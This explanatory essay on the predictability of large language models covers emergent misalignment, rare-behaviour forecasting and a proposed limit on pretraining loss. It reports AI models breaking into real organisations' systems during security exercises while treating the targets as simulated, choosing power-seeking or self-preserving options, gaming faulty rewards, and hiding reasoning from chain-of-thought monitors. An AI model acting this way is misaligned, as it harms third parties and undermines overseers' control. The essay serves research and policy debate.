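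Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 new prompts. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted it as misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two open models showed it both times, both of them instruction-trained and above 200 billion parameters; three others showed it once. A laboratory that tried the training on small models first would probably have decided it was harmless. This fits the 2022 paper's warning that small models are a poor guide to the surprises in large ones. The size threshold isn't general, though. Other researchers had found a misalignment rate of about 42% in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on medical data.

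The misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had mostly learned its task. In one run, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and still showed no significant misalignment. Stopping early is therefore a practical remedy, but Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping points by testing for misalignment during training. A developer who didn't suspect a problem would have had no reason to run those tests.

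Now that researchers know about the effect, they can forecast it to some extent. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, increased. Forecasters had to predict the outcome from the data before any training. The score is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case where the problem appeared above one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. The researchers' own method scored 0.80 on datasets and stronger models that were new to it. It combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared before and how the model behaved before training.

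That is well above chance, though the outcomes were answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used their method to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models usually did better on those questions, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed little benefit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found early signals in models' internal activity before fine-tuning. Both methods start from a kind of misbehaviour that someone has already named, whereas the 2025 finding was a surprise because people hadn't known they needed to check for it.

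### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

A behavior that developers already worry about may be too rare to appear in testing. A model might refuse a dangerous request in every test and still comply once among millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) showed that developers can often estimate this risk from a much smaller sample.

They began with a finer measurement. A single reply either contains harmful instructions or doesn't, but each query has some probability of producing them, even if every reply so far has been a refusal. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated that probability for each query in a sample and looked at the highest values. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. They found that it approximately follows

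$$-\ln Q(n) = K\,n^{-\gamma},$$

where K and γ are positive constants that they fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. This is a power law like the one for loss, with the number of queries in place of the number of parameters.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 100. The negative logarithm of the probability has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will draw a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 32% of the time. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and perhaps never seen a harmful reply would have good reason to delay the release.

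Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different instructions about its role and forecast how likely it was to choose options that increased its power or kept it running. For the worst instructions, the average error was 5 percentage points.

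This is evidence that a model's outputs are partly predictable. The rate of a rare failure may follow a curve even though nobody can predict the next reply. The evidence is narrow, however, because the small sample and the later queries came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses. The researchers also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models receive billions.

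### Misconduct in cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of them in July. In each case Anthropic was running a security exercise from the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models continued the exercise against unrelated systems.

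The ability involved was not much of a surprise. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR couldn't find the upper limit of the model's ability, but the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. Anthropic was also testing these models for hacking skills, so it expected them to have some. It did not foresee that they would use those skills on real targets despite signs that the targets were real.

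Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements mostly at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and the researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. A configuration error can't fully explain the behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

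Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not lead it to expect these incidents. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Yet it does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment, since it had already reported milder cases of both recklessness and self-serving reasoning. These statements are compatible because the company knew of the tendencies but not how far they would go in a setting it had not tried. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

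Once Anthropic's researchers knew what to look for, they could easily reproduce the behaviour. They built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The setting was also a simulation this time, so a model that treated it as one was correct.

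Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests. This was an early hint of the problem, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released the version without the exercises and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

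## Evidence from developers and governments: why models are deployed, and how policy used the argument

In 2022, Anthropic researchers sought to explain why companies would keep building and releasing large models without knowing what those models could do. Anthropic's choice of the more useful version of Mythos 5 is a small example of the pressure they described.

### The incentive to build

Ganguli et al. explained the deployment of models mainly in economic terms. A developer can use a scaling law to estimate roughly how much computing power it needs to reach a given loss, and so what the training run will cost. If something valuable improves smoothly as loss falls, the developer can also estimate the return. A search company doesn't need to know which queries a better model will answer well, because it earns money on the average over all of them. But a single dangerous ability can do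 harm however well the model performs on average, and people outside the company may bear most of the damage.

The cost is easier to calculate than the return, because no scaling law predicts how much revenue a lower loss will bring. The paper's claim therefore depends on finding a valuable output that improves as the loss falls. The film-rating experiment found one, but the calculation there was a reason not to invest. The argument works best for large companies that can spread the cost of one model over many uses.

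"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also lists scientific and prestige motives for developing and deploying large models. Scientists need these models to study how AI might help in fields such as medicine and law, and to test new algorithms by checking whether they shift the scaling law. Large models also bring an institution prestige, which helps it recruit researchers and sell unrelated services, and they can appeal to national pride.

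Cost, safety problems and the lack of standards weighed against developing and deploying large models. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train. About ten years earlier, a graduate student had trained AlexNet, then one of the larger AI models, for a few thousand dollars on a desktop computer with two graphics chips. Developers also had no robust way to stop a model from producing abusive text or inventing facts, and they hadn't agreed on what a safe release looked like. But high costs don't deter companies that can afford them. The lack of standards hinders cautious developers, who have to write their own rules, but it also means nobody has grounds to stop careless ones.

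As evidence that developers were acting on these motives, Anthropic's researchers listed nine language models with between 100 and 530 billion parameters that other organisations had announced since GPT-3, or ten counting GPT-3 itself. The developers were in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea, and announcements spiked about a year after GPT-3's. The list left out models that use only some of their parameters for each token, so it understates how many large models were announced. It is good evidence that many organisations wanted such models, but weaker evidence that scaling laws were the reason, since companies might have been copying a rival's success.

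Universities were falling behind in large-scale AI research. The largest language model that anyone could download for free had 20 billion parameters. Over a decade, the computing power used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold, while academia's share of them had dropped sharply. These figures may be affected by sampling bias, according to the paper's appendix. They also cover only computationally intensive projects, so they show academics dropping out of the most expensive work, not a decline in academic AI research as a whole.

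### More developers, but not simply larger models

The paper predicted that the next few years would bring "a proliferation of actors building ever-larger models". Anthropic became one of them when it released the first Claude model in March 2023.

Competition has increased since then. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Rivals now catch up faster, but those rivals could be just a handful of rich companies. The growth of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is better evidence that the technology has spread. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026,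 the largest with a trillion parameters.

The "ever-larger" half of the forecast needs more qualification. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-author of the 2022 paper and now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese press account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so 10²⁶ is roughly 300 times as many, a modest increase for six years in this industry.

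Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the gains. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Developers still need enormous amounts of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So the incentive the 2022 paper described can be as strong as ever, even as outsiders learn less and less from the size of the final training run.

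### Five recommendations and the people who made them

Anthropic's researchers made five recommendations, starting with publicly supported computing power for academics. They noted that the Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion to build, while a frontier language model cost between $1 million and $10 million to train. They conceded that letting more people build large models could make it harder to coordinate on safety, but argued that academics have much less reason than companies to release models commercially. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, but the pilot can't be credited to the paper because a government task force was already studying the idea when the paper came out.

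They also asked developers to improve their red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail before its release, and to publish their methods. Developers still lack a common standard for this. In November 2026 Pachocki called on developers to agree on how to evaluate new models and how to red-team safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

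"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" suggested oversight bodies that could criticise a company publicly, board members who represent civil society, and outside audits. It also recommended that voluntary best practices develop into standards and laws. Some developers have since published safety frameworks. According to the industry's Frontier Model Forum, these specify in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Because such frameworks address dangers that someone has already thought of, they give little protection against the kind of surprise the paper described.

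*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) also called for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for new abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a method from Epoch AI, funded by Google DeepMind, for combining results from different tests. The method can detect a rapid acceleration in AI progress, and its code is public, but it doesn't search for new abilities because it combines scores from existing tests.

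The remaining recommendation was research on sudden jumps, which several groups have since taken up, among them Lourie and colleagues and Naidu and colleagues.

None of the five was a direct request for companies to train fewer models or release them more slowly. This matters because the researchers worked for a company that was building such models. It is convenient for a developer to claim that others would build them anyway and that large models are a predictable investment. But the researchers also published unflattering results about their own models and argued for giving outsiders some power over companies like theirs. Readers outside the company can check their public list of nine rival models, but not their anecdotal estimate of how often abilities jump.

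### Unpredictability as a reason to regulate

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) described an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Like the 2022 paper, it argued that models improve smoothly overall but can gain specific abilities suddenly, and that the range of tasks they can perform is too wide to test exhaustively. It concluded that regulators should require thorough testing before release.

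Anderljung et al. acknowledged that researchers disputed whether abilities jump suddenly, but their conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. Even if every ability improved gradually under a suitable scoring rule, regulators would still need to test a finished model to find out what it can do. The dispute matters more for rules that apply before training, because those require forecasting what the model will be able to do.

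Lawmakers have partly avoided the forecasting problem by regulating models according to computing power, which developers know in advance. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers, but capable models could fall below that level too if algorithms keep improving. Loss is an obvious alternative because it measures how well the training worked rather than how much computing power it used.

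### The case for a limit on loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a suitable milestone. Chain-of-thought monitoring checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

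His reasoning closely resembles the 2022 argument. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but he doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. A limit on loss would let developers stop before such abilities appear, without needing to know what they are. The limit also applies before reinforcement learning begins, and loss doesn't hit a ceiling the way scores on ordinary tests do.

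OpenAI may be close to that range. It measures loss on code from its own codebase, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. Cotra and Denain put the recent rate of decline at about 0.156 a year. If that rate continued from the unreleased model, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Its losses have been falling this fast for less than a year, so this estimate is rough.

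Losses from different laboratories are not directly comparable, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim objects that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. The difference can be corrected for, as Ivanov did in his own comparison, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

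### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, a co-author of the 2022 paper, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the losses of Anthropic's models and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that using loss as a limit has serious drawbacks.

The most important limitation is that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and 机器之心 gives the figures.

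| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The scores don't seem to be specific to Anthropic's version, since o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1 on Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

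The gap could also last for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. If developers had adopted a limit in 2023 that was just below GPT-4's loss, it would have done little to restrain OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss higher than it needs to be. They could change how they reduce the learning rate at the end of a run, or train the model partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company loses almost nothing if reinforcement learning still produces a good product. Lowering a score for the finished model is harder, because the company must either sell a worse model or lie about how well it performs.

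In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token in the test makes the loss infinite, although the model may be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, since they could inspect the training code or briefly train the model further to see whether its loss drops. They would find it harder to decide whether a company that had switched to a new training objective was cheating or had found a better method.

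The objection most directly relevant to safety is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score at the expense of the task. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking faulty environments to some recent incidents.

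Kaplan also compared four recent Claude models on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. From smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This fits his view that stronger pretrained models learn more from alignment training, but the evidence is weak because it covers only four models. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to show awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

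OpenAI, however, found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 机器之心 also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding but says developers can build stronger monitors from the same improved pretraining. It is uncertain whether those monitors would keep up, so neither company has shown that its preferred kind of training is safer.

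### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He fitted a linear formula to his 19 open-weight models, predicting each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base model. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Progress at fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

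Ivanov infers that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. It might not, because companies facing a limit would probably move money and researchers into reinforcement learning, which would make progress at fixed loss faster than it was in his data. The result could also be biased in the opposite direction, because open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, and they would gain less from this if the closed models slowed down too.

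Even under an effective limit on loss, companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, then advance quickly once the limit ended or one of them broke it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's concerns. Larsen and colleagues share this concern, and also think that reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit because a delay would give more time for safety work and developers could tighten the rules later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better pretraining algorithms.

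Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised. And he wants a waiting period before a company uses a new model for research into AI capabilities. These measures would catch gains that don't show up in loss. But most of them require a trained model to test, so they can't replace a limit that applies before the model exists.
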